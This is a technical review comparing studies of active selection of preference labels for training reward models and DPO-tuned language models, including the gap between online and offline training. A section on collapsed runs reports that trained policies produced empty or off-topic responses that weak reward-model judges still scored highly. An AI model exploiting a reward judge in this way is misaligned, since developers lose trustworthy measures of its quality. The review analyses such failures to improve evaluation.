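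Training a policy on recordings can hide differences between reward models. If the recordings show only expert behaviour, the policy can do well by imitating them and largely ignoring the reward. Zhou and Biyik checked for this by also training policies with every reward set to zero. On most tasks, these policies scored at the lower end of the range and policies trained with the true reward scored at the upper end, so the reward did matter. The likelier reason for similar results across reward models is that even the weaker ones were good enough for these tasks.

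The result may not hold when a policy collects its own experience, because an error in the reward can then lead it to behave in ways that no recording contains. Lee and colleagues trained policies this way and judged them by the true reward or by how often they completed the task, so the gains they found on harder tasks were improvements in the robots' behaviour.

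## Does active selection train better reward models for language?

Active selection trained better reward models for language in most published tests, but the size of the gain is uncertain. Five studies since 2024 report that reward models for text learned more from actively selected labels than from random ones, while an earlier test on human judgments of summaries found no significant gain. Four of the five studies that found a gain froze the language model and trained only a small network on its internal features. This leaves far fewer weights to be uncertain about, which makes the problem more like the robot tasks where active selection worked well.

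### No gain on summaries of Reddit posts

Gleave and Irving (2022) ran an early test of active selection in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. They estimated that 100,000 comparisons of summaries, at five minutes each, would take more than four years of full-time work. For their test, they took 92,858 comparisons that people had already made between machine-written summaries of Reddit posts, hid the answers and let a program choose which answers to reveal.

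Their reward models started from a language model with 417 million parameters, which is small by today's standards. They built an ensemble by copying this model several times, giving each copy a new final layer with random weights and fine-tuning all the layers. They trained each copy on its own random half of the comparisons, counting each comparison twice. For each of the 4,096 labels, the program drew 16 comparisons at random and picked one. They tested three rules for picking: entropy (which they call uncertainty sampling), ensemble disagreement (which they call variance selection) and Thompson sampling, which draws one copy at random and picks the comparison to which that copy assigns the highest reward.

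Across five random seeds, no selection rule produced reward models that predicted people's choices significantly better than random sampling did. The result was the same with 1,024 labels and when the models were tested on summaries of news articles.

The experiment could easily have missed a small gain. Even with the full training set, a model of this size agreed with people only 61.8% of the time, with a margin of error of 3 points. That is about 12 points better than guessing, and a gain of a point or two from better queries could be smaller than the variation between runs.

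Gleave and Irving then tested whether the uncertainty estimates were to blame. They trained a model on all the human labels, treated its predictions as the truth and trained new ensembles on answers sampled from it, so that they could calculate each ensemble's true error on every comparison. The ensembles' average predictions were well calibrated, but the disagreement between copies predicted their errors poorly. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was about 0.25 with 3 copies and never exceeded 0.36, even with 42. Gleave and Irving suspected that copies fine-tuned from one model stay too similar.

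A correlation of 0.36 is weak but not useless. If disagreement and error both followed bell curves, the comparison with the most disagreement out of 16 would have an error about 0.6 standard deviations above average. So poor estimates may not be the whole explanation. A model can also have a large error on a comparison and still learn little from one noisy answer to it.

Gleave and Irving also cautioned that a fixed pool may understate the benefit of active selection, because newly generated pairs of summaries might be more informative than any in the dataset.

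### Two responses out of a hundred

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) gave the selection rule many more pairs to choose from. For each prompt, Gemini Nano, a small language model, wrote 100 responses, which make 4,950 possible pairs. The reward model was an ensemble of ten small networks that read features from the frozen Gemini Nano. During training, a penalty pulled each network back towards its random starting weights, which kept the ten different from one another. A simulated annotator, built on the larger Gemini Pro and fitted to human preferences, answered the queries with Bradley–Terry noise.

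Each reward model was tested by having it pick the best of 100 new responses to a prompt. Its score was the calculated rate at which the annotator would prefer that response to an ordinary one from Gemini Nano. Random sampling, which compared two responses drawn straight from the language model, needed 30,000 queries to reach a score that double Thompson sampling reached with about a tenth as many.

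The infomax rule, which works much like Gleave and Irving's variance selection, did very well early on but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it keeps refining its reward estimates for responses already known to be poor, which doesn't help find the best of 100 responses. Double Thompson sampling mostly compares strong candidates, so it suits this test particularly well. But a rule that favoured high-reward responses without using any uncertainty estimate did much worse than double Thompson sampling, so comparing strong candidates wasn't enough by itself.

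The tenfold saving may depend on how the data was stored, because each learner trained only on its latest 3,200 answers. After 3,000 queries, the active learner could still train on everything it had collected, but after 30,000, the random learner had discarded about nine-tenths of its answers. The random learner had learned from those answers earlier, but it might have needed fewer queries if it had kept them. Dwaracherla and colleagues also tuned some training settings separately for each rule by running the experiment repeatedly, which would be expensive with real annotators.

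### Adding variety on the same human data

In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) tested active selection on the human comparisons that Gleave and Irving had used and found a clear gain. They argue that the earlier approach chose redundant comparisons, the usual problem when a rule scores queries one at a time but picks them in batches.

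Drawing 16 candidates at a time, as Gleave and Irving did, limits this problem but doesn't remove it. A kind of comparison that makes up 5% of the pool appears in 56% of random groups of 16, so a rule that always selected that kind when it was present could use more than half of its budget on it.

The new method, BAL-PM, adds a score for variety:

score = information gain + β · [log D(x) − ψ(n(x) + 1) / d].

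Here x is the prompt, such as the post to be summarised, and D(x) grows with the distance from x to its neighbours in the language model's feature space. The term n(x) counts the prompts already chosen within that neighbourhood, d is the number of features, ψ grows roughly like a logarithm, and β sets how much variety matters. A prompt scores higher if it is unlike the others in the pool, and its score falls whenever the program picks a similar one.

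The program updates n(x) after every pick, so the variety score changes within a batch, while the information gain stays fixed until the model is retrained. The variety score needs no labels, which should help during a cold start. Melo and colleagues estimated information gain with an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen language model.

BAL-PM matched random sampling with 33% fewer labels on Reddit posts and 68% fewer on news articles. It also beat other information-gain rules that add randomness to avoid duplicates. Because real people supplied the labels, this is some of the best evidence that active selection can work with human preferences.

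These savings are measured by log-likelihood, which depends on how well a model judges its confidence as well as on how often it is correct. Suppose two models each predict 70% of choices correctly. If one always reports 90% confidence and the other always reports 70%, their average log-likelihoods are −0.76 and −0.61, respectively. BAL-PM's savings could therefore be smaller when measured by accuracy, the measure Gleave and Irving used.

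### Comparisons that are neither too close nor too easy

A D-optimal design can also produce variety without a separate score for it. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, applied one to the features in the last layer of a small reward network. It uses Fisher information, which measures how precisely a set of answers would determine the reward weights:

Fisher information = sum over pairs of p(1 − p) · (Φ₁ − Φ₂)(Φ₁ − Φ₂)ᵀ.

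Φ₁ and Φ₂ are the features of the two responses, and p is the predicted probability that the annotator prefers the first. The design chooses the batch that maximises the determinant of this matrix, which favours pairs whose feature differences point in many directions.

With a single feature whose weight is 1, the formula reduces to p(1 − p) times the squared difference:

| Difference between responses | Chance that the better one wins | Entropy | Fisher information |
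|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 1.00 bits | 0.002 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.41 bits | 0.44 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.02 bits | 0.09 |

An entropy rule would pick the first pair, and a rule based on the largest predicted gap would pick the last. Fisher information is highest for the middle pair, whose responses differ clearly but whose outcome isn't certain.

Shen and colleagues compared eight methods, including random sampling, using features from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each round, each method chose between 125 and 1,000 comparisons from 20,000 candidates, and existing reward models supplied the preference labels. They measured how well the trained model ranked 500 responses to each test prompt, and the quality of the response it ranked first. Across five seeds, D-optimal selection and a version that also accounts for earlier labels did better than the other methods and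 varied less from run to run. The paper shows this advantage as learning curves but doesn't state how many labels were saved.

Smaller batches improved the two D-optimal rules. Retraining the small network on 10,000 labels took only a few minutes, so updating it often was practical. Comparing responses to different prompts also made learning more efficient in most cases, and helped the entropy rule most. A reward model can label such pairs easily because it scores every response. People may find it much harder to compare responses to unrelated prompts, such as a recipe and an answer about tax.

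### Pairs whose winner is still in doubt

Zhao and Jun, who object that D-optimal selection ignores the position of a confidence interval, also propose a simple greedy rule. An interval that excludes zero already settles the winner, so the rule scores each pair by how far its interval would have to shrink to do so:

remaining uncertainty = half the interval's width − |estimated reward gap|.

Here are three invented pairs:

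| Pair | Confidence interval for the reward gap | Width | Estimated gap | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 to 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| B | −0.02 to 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| C | −0.6 to 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

A rule based on the widest interval picks A, even though its winner is already clear. Uncertainty sampling picks B, which is closest to a tie, even though the model's estimate of that gap is already very precise. The greedy rule picks C, which has both a wide interval and an uncertain winner.

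Zhao and Jun prove that the saving can be large in an artificial case. Suppose each query reveals one of d separate reward weights, and all the weights equal 1 except for one small weight ε. A width-based rule spreads its queries almost evenly, so it needs on the order of d/ε² labels to get every sign right. The greedy rule stops querying the large weights early and needs on the order of d + 1/ε² labels. With 100 weights and ε = 0.1, the width-based rule needs 10,000 labels and the greedy rule needs 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

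They tested the greedy rule on human comparisons of chatbot responses from Anthropic's helpful and harmless datasets. The features came from a frozen Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters, and they trained only a linear layer on top, using batches of 50 labels. Averaged over 50 runs, models trained on the greedy rule's selections predicted held-out preferences more accurately than models trained with random sampling or any of four active baselines. D-optimal selection did well early but then improved little, while uncertainty sampling started slowly but nearly caught up with the greedy rule.

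Zhao and Jun also tested whether the reward models could pick good responses. For each of 1,000 new prompts, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model generated eight responses, the trained reward model picked one, and two larger reward models scored the choice. The greedy rule did better than all five baselines on both models' scores at each of three label budgets, but some confidence intervals included zero.

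The percentages in this test can make small differences look large. Each one is the greedy rule's lead over a baseline, divided by the baseline's gain over picking a response at random. If the baseline gained 1 point and the greedy rule 1.05, the reported improvement is 5%. If they gained 0.2 and 0.25, it is 25%, even though the lead is the same.

The rule's main weakness is that it can use many labels on differences that hardly matter. With a reward gap of 0.1, people prefer the better response only 52.5% of the time. Identifying the better response from labels on that pair alone would take about 1,500 labels, although choosing the wrong one would do little harm. Labels on related pairs reduce the number needed, but the rule still treats every uncertain comparison as worth resolving, however small the gap.

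### Marking maths solutions step by step

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, studied a different kind of query. A process reward model judges each step of a solution, so the annotator, a reasoning model called QwQ-32B, identified the first step with an error instead of comparing two responses.

ActPRM trains a 7-billion-parameter maths model with an ensemble of output layers. It sends a solution for labelling if, at any step up to the first predicted error, the average prediction is less than 95% confident or the output layers disagree by more than a set amount. With labels for half of a pool of 100,000 solutions, it matched training on the full pool. At that point, it scored 3.3 points higher than random sampling on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step.

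Duan and colleagues trained one model on all 100,000 solutions in shuffled order and used its intermediate versions as the results for smaller random samples, rather than running a separate experiment with random sampling. Those versions did learn from random data, but they had less training per label than ActPRM, which dropped confident cases from each batch and then took a training step on the rest. By the end, ActPRM had used 62.5% of the labels but taken as many steps as the full run, or 1.6 times as many steps per label. Some of the 3.3 points could come from those extra steps.

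They also chose ActPRM's two thresholds by trying 12 combinations and comparing scores on ProcessBench itself. Most combinations beat the random curve, so this tuning probably doesn't explain the whole lead, but it may have inflated the reported figure.

A second comparison used equal amounts of data. The trained ActPRM model filtered a new pool of about 1.06 million solutions and kept the 53% for which its predictions were less certain. Duan and colleagues then continued training the model on 256,000 solutions drawn either from the kept set or from the whole pool. Training on the kept set gave consistently better results.

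This is stronger evidence that a trained model can usefully filter its next batch of data. The model would already have been confident about roughly 120,000 of the random solutions. But both versions started from the actively trained model, so the comparison doesn't show whether active selection was better from the beginning.

### What separates the successes from the failure

| Study | What was trained | Who answered | Result against random sampling |
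|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | Whole language model | People | No significant gain |
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Small networks on frozen features | Reward model | About a tenth of the queries at the level of 30,000 random ones |
| Melo and colleagues | Small networks on frozen features | People | 33% and 68% fewer labels |
| Shen and colleagues | Small network on frozen features | Reward models | Better learning curves |
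| Zhao and Jun | Linear layer on frozen features | People | Better learning curves |
| Duan and colleagues | Whole language model with several output layers | Language model | 3.3 points at half the labels, with a weak control |

Melo and colleagues succeeded with the same human comparisons of Reddit summaries that Gleave and Irving used, so the human answers don't explain why Gleave and Irving failed. Melo and colleagues changed at least two other things: they froze the language model and chose varied prompts. Comparing the two studies can't show which change mattered more.

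Freezing the language model makes it easier to build an ensemble whose members differ. Small networks take little compute to train, and holding each one near its own random starting weights can keep them different. Freezing may not be necessary, though. Duan and colleagues trained the whole model and still reported a gain. So did Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, using a reward model with 9 billion parameters and a simulated annotator. To estimate the reward model's uncertainty, they added 100 small networks that learned from its features without changing them. Each network included a fixed random part that kept it different from the others.

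For each prompt, their program chose the pair with the highest variance among 16 responses. It needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match a method that used 200,000. That method drew all its responses from the original language model, so the tenfold reduction in labels reflects both better choices of pairs and fresher responses. A closer control, which picked random pairs from 16 fresh responses, performed worse than active selection, but the paper shows the difference only as a curve.

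The variance rule did better here than in the 2024 study by Dwaracherla and colleagues, where it fell behind as labels accumulated. One possible reason is that the language model improved during training, so fewer of the 16 candidates were poor responses not worth learning about.

Variety among the queries seems to help, whether the selection rule adds it directly or gets it from an optimal design. In one of Zhao and Jun's simulations, uncertainty sampling concentrated on a group of difficult pairs that all tested the same direction in feature space, so it learned too little about the other directions and did much worse than the other methods. Duan and colleagues found a similar benefit from variety in the pool itself. A model trained on 100,000 solutions to different problems scored nearly 10 points higher than one trained on a larger set covering far fewer problems. That comparison didn't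 involve active selection, and the two sets also differed in their annotators.

The number of labels alone doesn't explain the failure either. Gleave and Irving collected 4,096 labels, more than the roughly 3,000 that Dwaracherla and colleagues needed with double Thompson sampling to match 30,000 random queries. But Gleave and Irving fine-tuned hundreds of millions of weights, while Dwaracherla and colleagues trained much smaller networks.

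A model annotator also gives a selection rule more pairs to choose from, because it can label newly generated responses. Dwaracherla and colleagues could therefore choose from 4,950 pairs for each prompt, while Gleave and Irving chose each comparison to label from 16 existing ones. This wider choice may partly explain the larger gain, but unusually consistent answers probably don't, since the simulated annotator gave the same answer twice only about 62% of the time on average. Melo and colleagues cite agreement rates of 60% to 75% among human labellers.

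The frozen-feature studies mostly tested the same kind of small network that they used to choose the data. Their savings might not carry over if developers later fine-tune a whole model on the same labels, a problem Lowell and colleagues found with text classifiers. Melikidze and colleagues found that a better reward model does not guarantee a better policy.

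## Does active selection improve language models trained directly on preferences?

In several studies, active selection improved language models trained with DPO by a few percentage points, but the broadest test found no consistent gain over random sampling. With DPO, a selection rule can use the policy's implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), to choose which pairs to label. Researchers disagree about whether to label pairs with a large or a small gap in that reward. The broadest test used only a large-gap rule, which had already done worse than random sampling in parts of two earlier studies.

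### Looking for confident mistakes

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, introduced a rule with two stages:

1. The current model writes eight responses to each prompt in a large random sample. The rule estimates the entropy of the responses as the average of −log π(y|x), and keeps the prompts with the highest values. These are prompts to which the model could plausibly give many different responses.
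2. The model writes two responses to each remaining prompt. The rule measures the model's certainty about the pair, which is the gap between the two implicit rewards, |r̂(y₁) − r̂(y₂)|. The pairs with the largest gaps go to the annotator.

For summaries of Reddit posts, the first stage narrowed 8,192 prompts to 2,048, and the second picked 128 pairs from those. After each batch of 128 labels, the researchers reset the model to its starting weights and retrained it on all the labels collected so far.

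The second stage may seem backwards, because a large gap means that the model already makes a confident prediction. The argument for it is that some of these predictions are wrong, and that DPO corrects confident mistakes most strongly. When DPO trains on a pair, it multiplies the update by

w = σ(r̂(loser) − r̂(winner)).

If the gap is 4, the weight w is 0.98 when the annotator prefers the response that the model ranked lower, and 0.02 when the annotator agrees with the model. For a pair with no gap, w is 0.5 whichever response the annotator prefers. A confident mistake therefore gets about twice the weight of an undecided pair, while a confident correct prediction gets almost none.

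The rule can't identify mistaken predictions in advance. If the model ranks a share *a* of its large-gap pairs correctly, their average weight is close to 1 − *a*, which exceeds 0.5 only when the model is wrong on more than half of them. The weight alone therefore doesn't justify the rule, even for a model that ranks pairs no better than chance. Large-gap pairs may still help because their two responses probably differ more, which also makes the update larger. Either way, the rule should become less useful as the model's rankings improve.

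Muldrew and colleagues tested active selection on two small models, a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 that completed film reviews and an 805-million-parameter Pythia that summarised Reddit posts. GPT-4 labelled the pairs and judged the results. The table gives each trained model's win rate, averaged over nine seeds, against the starting model for reviews and against human-written summaries for Reddit posts.

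| Task | Labels | Random sampling | Certainty only | Entropy, then certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 128 | 67% | 68% | 68% |
| Reviews | 256 | 76% | 82% | 81% |
| Reviews | 512 | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Reviews | 768 | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| Summaries | 128 | 51% | 52% | 53% |
| Summaries | 256 | 55% | 56% | 55% |
| Summaries | 384 | 55% | 58% | 59% |
| Summaries | 512 | 56% | 60% | 59% |

Active selection made no clear difference in the first batch. Before any training, the policy is identical to the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and the gaps between rewards are all tied. With more labels, selecting by certainty beat random sampling by 1 to 6 points, with standard errors of about 1 point or less. Selecting by entropy alone ranged from 2 points worse than random to 2 points better. Combining certainty and entropy did best on reviews at the two largest budgets but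 had no consistent advantage on summaries, so the paper recommends the simpler certainty rule.

On summaries, selecting by certainty reached a 56% win rate with 256 labels. Random sampling needed 512 labels to reach that rate, but it was only one percentage point behind at 256.

These gains may also depend on a reliable annotator. If an annotator mislabels a pair that the model ranks correctly and confidently, the bad label gets the same weight, 0.98, as a real correction. GPT-4 gave the same answer more than 90% of the time when asked twice, which kept such errors rare.

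### When small gaps work better

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, found the opposite with LLaMA-3-8B. Training on pairs with the smallest gaps worked better than training on random pairs, which worked better than training on pairs with the largest gaps. The order was the same whether the rule chose among the 28 possible pairs from eight responses to one prompt or among prompts with one random pair each. The reward model PairRM labelled the pairs, and both PairRM and GPT-4 judged the trained models. The paper plots the advantage over random sampling but does not state its size.

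Adding the 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps to the other 15,000 significantly lowered the win rate. In a longer experiment with three rounds of 5,000 labels, choosing small-gap pairs improved performance in every round, while random sampling improved it for only the first round or two before it fell.

The two studies started from different models. Yang and colleagues had already trained theirs with DPO on 10,000 preference pairs before the experiment. As a result, it ranked 63% of pairs correctly when the rule picked the largest gap for each prompt, compared with 55% when the rule picked the smallest. If the model is nearly certain about the large-gap pairs, their average weight in the DPO update is about 0.37, compared with about 0.5 for near-ties. Yang and colleagues also attribute the studies' disagreement to the starting point, since the large-gap rule assumes a model with no preference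 training and a very small dataset.

*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar reversal within one experiment. On Llama-2-7B, the rule from Muldrew and colleagues did well in the first round of labelling but later fell below random sampling. According to the paper, this was probably because the large-gap pairs were mostly mistakes at first and mostly correct predictions later. The rule performed well on Gemma-2B, so the change doesn't happen at the same point for every model.

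### Choosing prompts with an outside reward model

Researchers can also choose prompts before training starts, using a separate reward model instead of the policy's own implicit reward. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, generated five responses to each prompt and used a reward model to predict the probability that each response would beat each of the others. A prompt's preference variance is the average squared distance of these probabilities from one half. Two responses with a reward gap of 2 give a probability of 0.88 and a variance of 0.145, while a gap of 0.2 gives 0.55 and 0.0025.

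The paper proves that the size of a prompt's average DPO update is at most a constant times the cube root of its preference variance. So if all the responses are about equally good, training on them can't change the model much. But the bound is loose. The first example above has 58 times the variance of the second, yet its bound is only about four times as high. An upper bound also doesn't guarantee that high-variance prompts produce large updates.

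In the main experiment, Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on either the half of the prompts with the highest variance or a random half. They used two datasets and three performance measures, which gives 12 comparisons. The models trained on the high-variance half scored higher in 11 and tied in one, with leads of up to 3.4 points and an average of 1.6. The standard error of each score was between 1 and 2 points, so most of the individual leads could be due to chance. The consistent direction is better evidence, and it held when they repeated the comparisons with a different value of β. However, the 12 results aren't independent, because they come from only four pairs of trained models.

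The paper's most striking result is weaker evidence for active selection. A model trained on the top 10% of prompts from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions, had a 37.0% win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark, against 36.4% for a model trained on the whole dataset. Without a random 10% for comparison, we can't tell whether the choice of prompts mattered. (The paper describes this dataset's labels as human annotations, but GPT-4 supplied the ratings in UltraFeedback.)

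Choosing prompts with large reward gaps can be compatible with choosing pairs with small ones, because the two rules use different rewards. A large gap under an outside reward model suggests that one response is better, while a small gap in the policy's implicit reward suggests that the policy hasn't learned this yet. Pairs with both properties may be the most useful, but finding them requires already having a good reward model, which could often label the pairs itself.

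### Covering new directions

Neither kind of gap shows whether a new pair would repeat information from earlier labels. *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Kveton, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by adapting D-optimal design to DPO. It uses last-layer features, as Shen and colleagues did for reward models, to choose pairs that differ in ways earlier labels haven't covered.

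The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3 with 5,000 prompts, each with two existing responses. They compared two versions of the method with random sampling, the large-gap rule and an earlier D-optimal rule. One version clearly did best at assigning high probabilities to the preferred responses, but it uses all the labels to decide which pairs to keep. It can therefore reduce training time but not annotation. The other version, which collects labels as it goes, was among the best three of the five methods at larger budgets. Neither version had a clear lead in the share of pairs ranked correctly.

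These results are limited evidence that active selection produces a better language model. Kveton and colleagues measured how well the trained models ranked existing responses and didn't test the models' own writing. A model can improve at ranking without writing better responses. The largest budgets also covered about four-fifths of the prompts, so the selection rules chose mostly the same prompts.

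ActiveDPO, the method from Lin and colleagues, extends this idea beyond the last layer. For each response, it computes the gradient of the implicit reward, which shows how the model's weights would have to change to raise that reward. It then picks the pair with the highest value of

√( gᵀ V⁻¹ g ),

where g is the difference between the two responses' gradients, and V records the directions of the pairs already chosen. Suppose V starts as the identity matrix and every g has length 1. After nine pairs in the same direction, a tenth scores only 0.32, while a pair in an unexplored direction scores 1. Because V changes after every choice, the rule also avoids near copies within a batch.

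A full gradient has as many entries as the model has weights, so to make the method practical, Lin and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and compressed each gradient to 8,192 numbers. In each round, the rule chose 50 of 3,000 pairs. They tested Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B on summarisation and question answering. ActiveDPO generally produced responses with higher average rewards than random sampling, the large-gap rule or an earlier D-optimal rule. The comparison with the D-optimal rule also includes the effect of fresh responses, because only that rule kept the original ones.

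The paper shows these gains only as curves, and in one case the methods performed almost equally by the final round. Lin and colleagues note that selection rules tend to perform more alike on larger models. The same reward model labelled the pairs and graded the results, so the experiment shows better agreement with that model but not necessarily better responses.

### A test with four models and six judges

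Oh and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, using a version of the entropy-then-gap rule. They trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on three tasks, which were avoiding harmful responses, being helpful and following general instructions. The judges were three reward models (DeBERTa, which is weak, Skywork, which is stronger, and Beaver, which is for safety), GPT-5 and two smaller versions of GPT-5. In each setting, the same judge labelled the pairs and scored the trained model against its starting version.

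Both selection methods had the same label budget and number of training steps. The training settings imply on the order of 10,000 labels per run, far more than the 768 in the largest experiment by Muldrew and colleagues. The paper reports 27 combinations of model, task and judge, each with three seeds:

| Task | Random sampling ahead | Active selection ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 6 | 6 |
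| Helpfulness | 5 | 1 |
| General instructions | 6 | 3 |
| Total | 17 | 10 |

Many of these leads are small compared with the variation between runs, but some of the losses for active selection are large. With GPT-5-mini judging harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B won 85% of comparisons after random sampling and 66% after active selection. For Qwen2.5-7B, the largest model, win rates with the three GPT-5 judges were 53 to 58% after random sampling. After active selection they were 49 to 52%, almost no improvement over the starting model.

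Oh and colleagues suggest strong pretraining as one explanation, and as another that the policy's own responses already make good training data. The second could explain why active selection would tie with random sampling, but not why it did worse. If the confident predictions were mostly correct, that would explain both, because training on such pairs changes the policy very little. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't report how often the selected predictions were right.

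Active selection was also slower. Each cycle of querying and updating took 181 seconds on one GPU, compared with 9 seconds for random sampling. Over 100 cycles, that is about five hours instead of 15 minutes. The added cost would still be small next to human labelling. If the GPU costs $4 an hour, the extra time adds about 19 cents per cycle, which is less than the US minimum wage for five minutes of work. When people provide the labels, the lack of a gain is therefore a stronger objection to active selection than the cost of computing.

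### Runs that collapsed

A model's win rate can rise even as its responses become useless. In one run of Gemma-2B with the Beaver judge, responses initially averaged 206 characters, but by step 500 all 16 sampled responses were empty. The judge still rated them above the starting model's responses more than 70% of the time. In another run, a model trained with DeBERTa answered a question about the chemical naphthalene with a claim about an election.

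To detect such failures, Oh and colleagues also tested every model on seven standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. In 7 of the 27 settings, average accuracy fell by more than 9 points with at least one of the selection methods:

| Model, task and judge | Change with random sampling | Change with active selection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, harmlessness, Beaver | −9.55 | +0.06 |
| Gemma-2B, harmlessness, DeBERTa | −12.35 | −0.39 |
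| Llama-3.2-3B, harmlessness, DeBERTa | −11.54 | −0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, instructions, Skywork | −10.44 | −0.68 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, instructions, DeBERTa | +1.11 | −9.42 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, instructions, Skywork | −9.44 | −9.50 |
| Gemma-2B, instructions, Skywork | −9.63 | −9.40 |

Active selection avoided the collapse in four settings, including both Gemma-2B harmlessness settings. Oh and colleagues conclude that it may make training more stable for fragile models. The evidence is thin, because a few failed runs account for most of the differences. The first random-sampling result in the table is −9.55 ± 15.90, which is consistent with two runs that barely changed and one that lost roughly 30 points. If the other averages have a similar cause, about six of the 81 random runs failed, compared with about three of the 81 active ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

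Active selection led random sampling by more than 2 points in six settings, and in all six, random sampling had lost more than 9 points of benchmark accuracy. In the 20 settings without a collapse of this size, random sampling had the higher win rate in 16 and led by an average of 5.7 points. Excluding the collapses favours random sampling, since a real user would face those failures. But the results still show that active selection's wins came from avoiding bad runs, with no sign that it improved the good ones.

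### Whether the studies contradict each other

The negative result applies to one selection rule. Oh and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they used only two preference datasets and no model above 7 billion parameters. Tests of large-gap selection in four studies fit together fairly well once the starting model and the number of labels are taken into account:

| Study | Starting model | Labels | Large-gap pairs compared with random pairs |
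|---|---|---|---|
| Muldrew and colleagues | Under 1 billion parameters, no preference training | 128 to 768 | 1 to 6 points better |
| Lin and colleagues | 2 to 7 billion parameters, no preference training | 50 per round | Good on Gemma-2B, worse in later rounds on Llama-2-7B |
| Yang and colleagues | 8 billion parameters, already trained on 10,000 preference pairs | Up to 20,000 | Worse |
| Oh and colleagues | 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, no preference training | Around 10,000 | Usually worse |

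The rule helped when the model had seen few preference labels and tended to hurt when it had seen many, as expected from the argument about confident mistakes. This pattern is suggestive, but the studies also differ in tasks, judges and training methods. Model size could explain the pattern instead, since the clearest success came from the smallest models.

Small-gap selection and preference variance both beat random sampling on models with 8 billion parameters, slightly larger than any that Oh and colleagues tested. So smaller models don't explain why these rules succeeded, and a strong pretrained model doesn't rule out a gain. But the gains were small or shown only as curves, and neither rule has been tested with the same range of judges.

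The choice of judge could matter a lot. For question answering, Lin and colleagues used the same DeBERTa reward model that gave high scores to incoherent responses in Oh and colleagues' study. Lin and colleagues had much smaller label budgets, which probably gave the policy less opportunity to exploit the reward model's flaws, but they didn't check general ability. Guo and colleagues have better evidence on this point because they used one model to label the training pairs and another to judge the results.

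## How much of the gain comes from fresh responses rather than from the choice of query?

When a method uses both fresh responses and active selection, the fresh responses probably account for most of its gain over random pairs from an old dataset. In online training, the current policy keeps generating new responses for the annotator to compare. An online method that also selects pairs actively therefore differs from random sampling from an old dataset in both the responses it uses and how it chooses pairs. The tenfold saving in labels that Asghari and colleagues reported, for instance, reflects both differences.

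On-policy data consists of responses that the current policy has just written, while off-policy data comes from other models or earlier versions of the policy. Fresh responses can help even without a selection rule because they show the mistakes that the policy makes now. For example, once a model has learned not to pad its summaries, it learns little from old pairs that compare padded summaries with concise ones. Two new summaries are more likely to differ in something the model still gets wrong.

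### What human raters preferred

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, compared online and offline training of a small version of Google's PaLM 2. The offline model trained on existing human comparisons. In online training, the current model wrote two responses to each prompt, a larger PaLM 2 picked the better one, and the model trained on that answer. They tested DPO and two alternatives that train on the same kind of pairs, IPO and SLiC. Human raters then compared the best online and offline models:

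| Task and training method | Online better | Tie | Offline better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, DPO | 64% | 29% | 8% |
| Reddit summaries, IPO | 65% | 31% | 4% |
| Reddit summaries, SLiC | 71% | 27% | 2% |
| Helpfulness, DPO | 59% | 21% | 20% |
| Harmlessness, DPO | 60% | 36% | 4% |

These differences are large, and no selection rule was involved. But they overstate the value of freshness, because the online models also had a different annotator and many more labels. Online DPO overtook offline DPO on summaries after about 4,000 training steps of 128 pairs each. By then, the annotator had labelled roughly 512,000 fresh pairs, while the Reddit dataset contains about 93,000 human comparisons.

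### The same labels, used online and offline

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran a better-controlled comparison in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They used an 11-billion-parameter model in place of human judgment to label an existing dataset. The offline policy trained directly on those labels. For online training, they used the same labels to fit a smaller preference model, which then judged the online policy's fresh responses. Neither policy received any further labels from the large model.

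The online policy reached a higher peak on all four datasets, and it generally did better when both policies had moved equally far from the starting model. Its lead was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for harmlessness and chatbot conversations. Better tuning doesn't explain its lead, because the researchers tried many settings for the offline policy and only one for the online policy. Using fresh responses required more computing but no extra human labels.

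To find out why online training helped, the researchers saved every pair from the online run and trained a new policy on the same pairs in shuffled order, so that only the order differed. Shuffling removed most of the benefit on three datasets, though on chatbot conversations the new policy came close to the online one. A small amount of shuffling did no harm. On those three datasets, most of the gain came from training on each pair while the policy was still writing similar responses. Selecting the best pairs from an old pool can't reproduce that timing.

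Better responses weren't enough either. The researchers had the large model label pairs written by the finished online policy, then trained a new policy on them from the start. The new policy improved only slightly on the starting model. A fixed dataset did help when its responses resembled the starting model's own, so a single round of new responses can give part of the benefit. These experiments used small models, mostly with 770 million parameters, but the gap between online and offline training remained with a larger policy.

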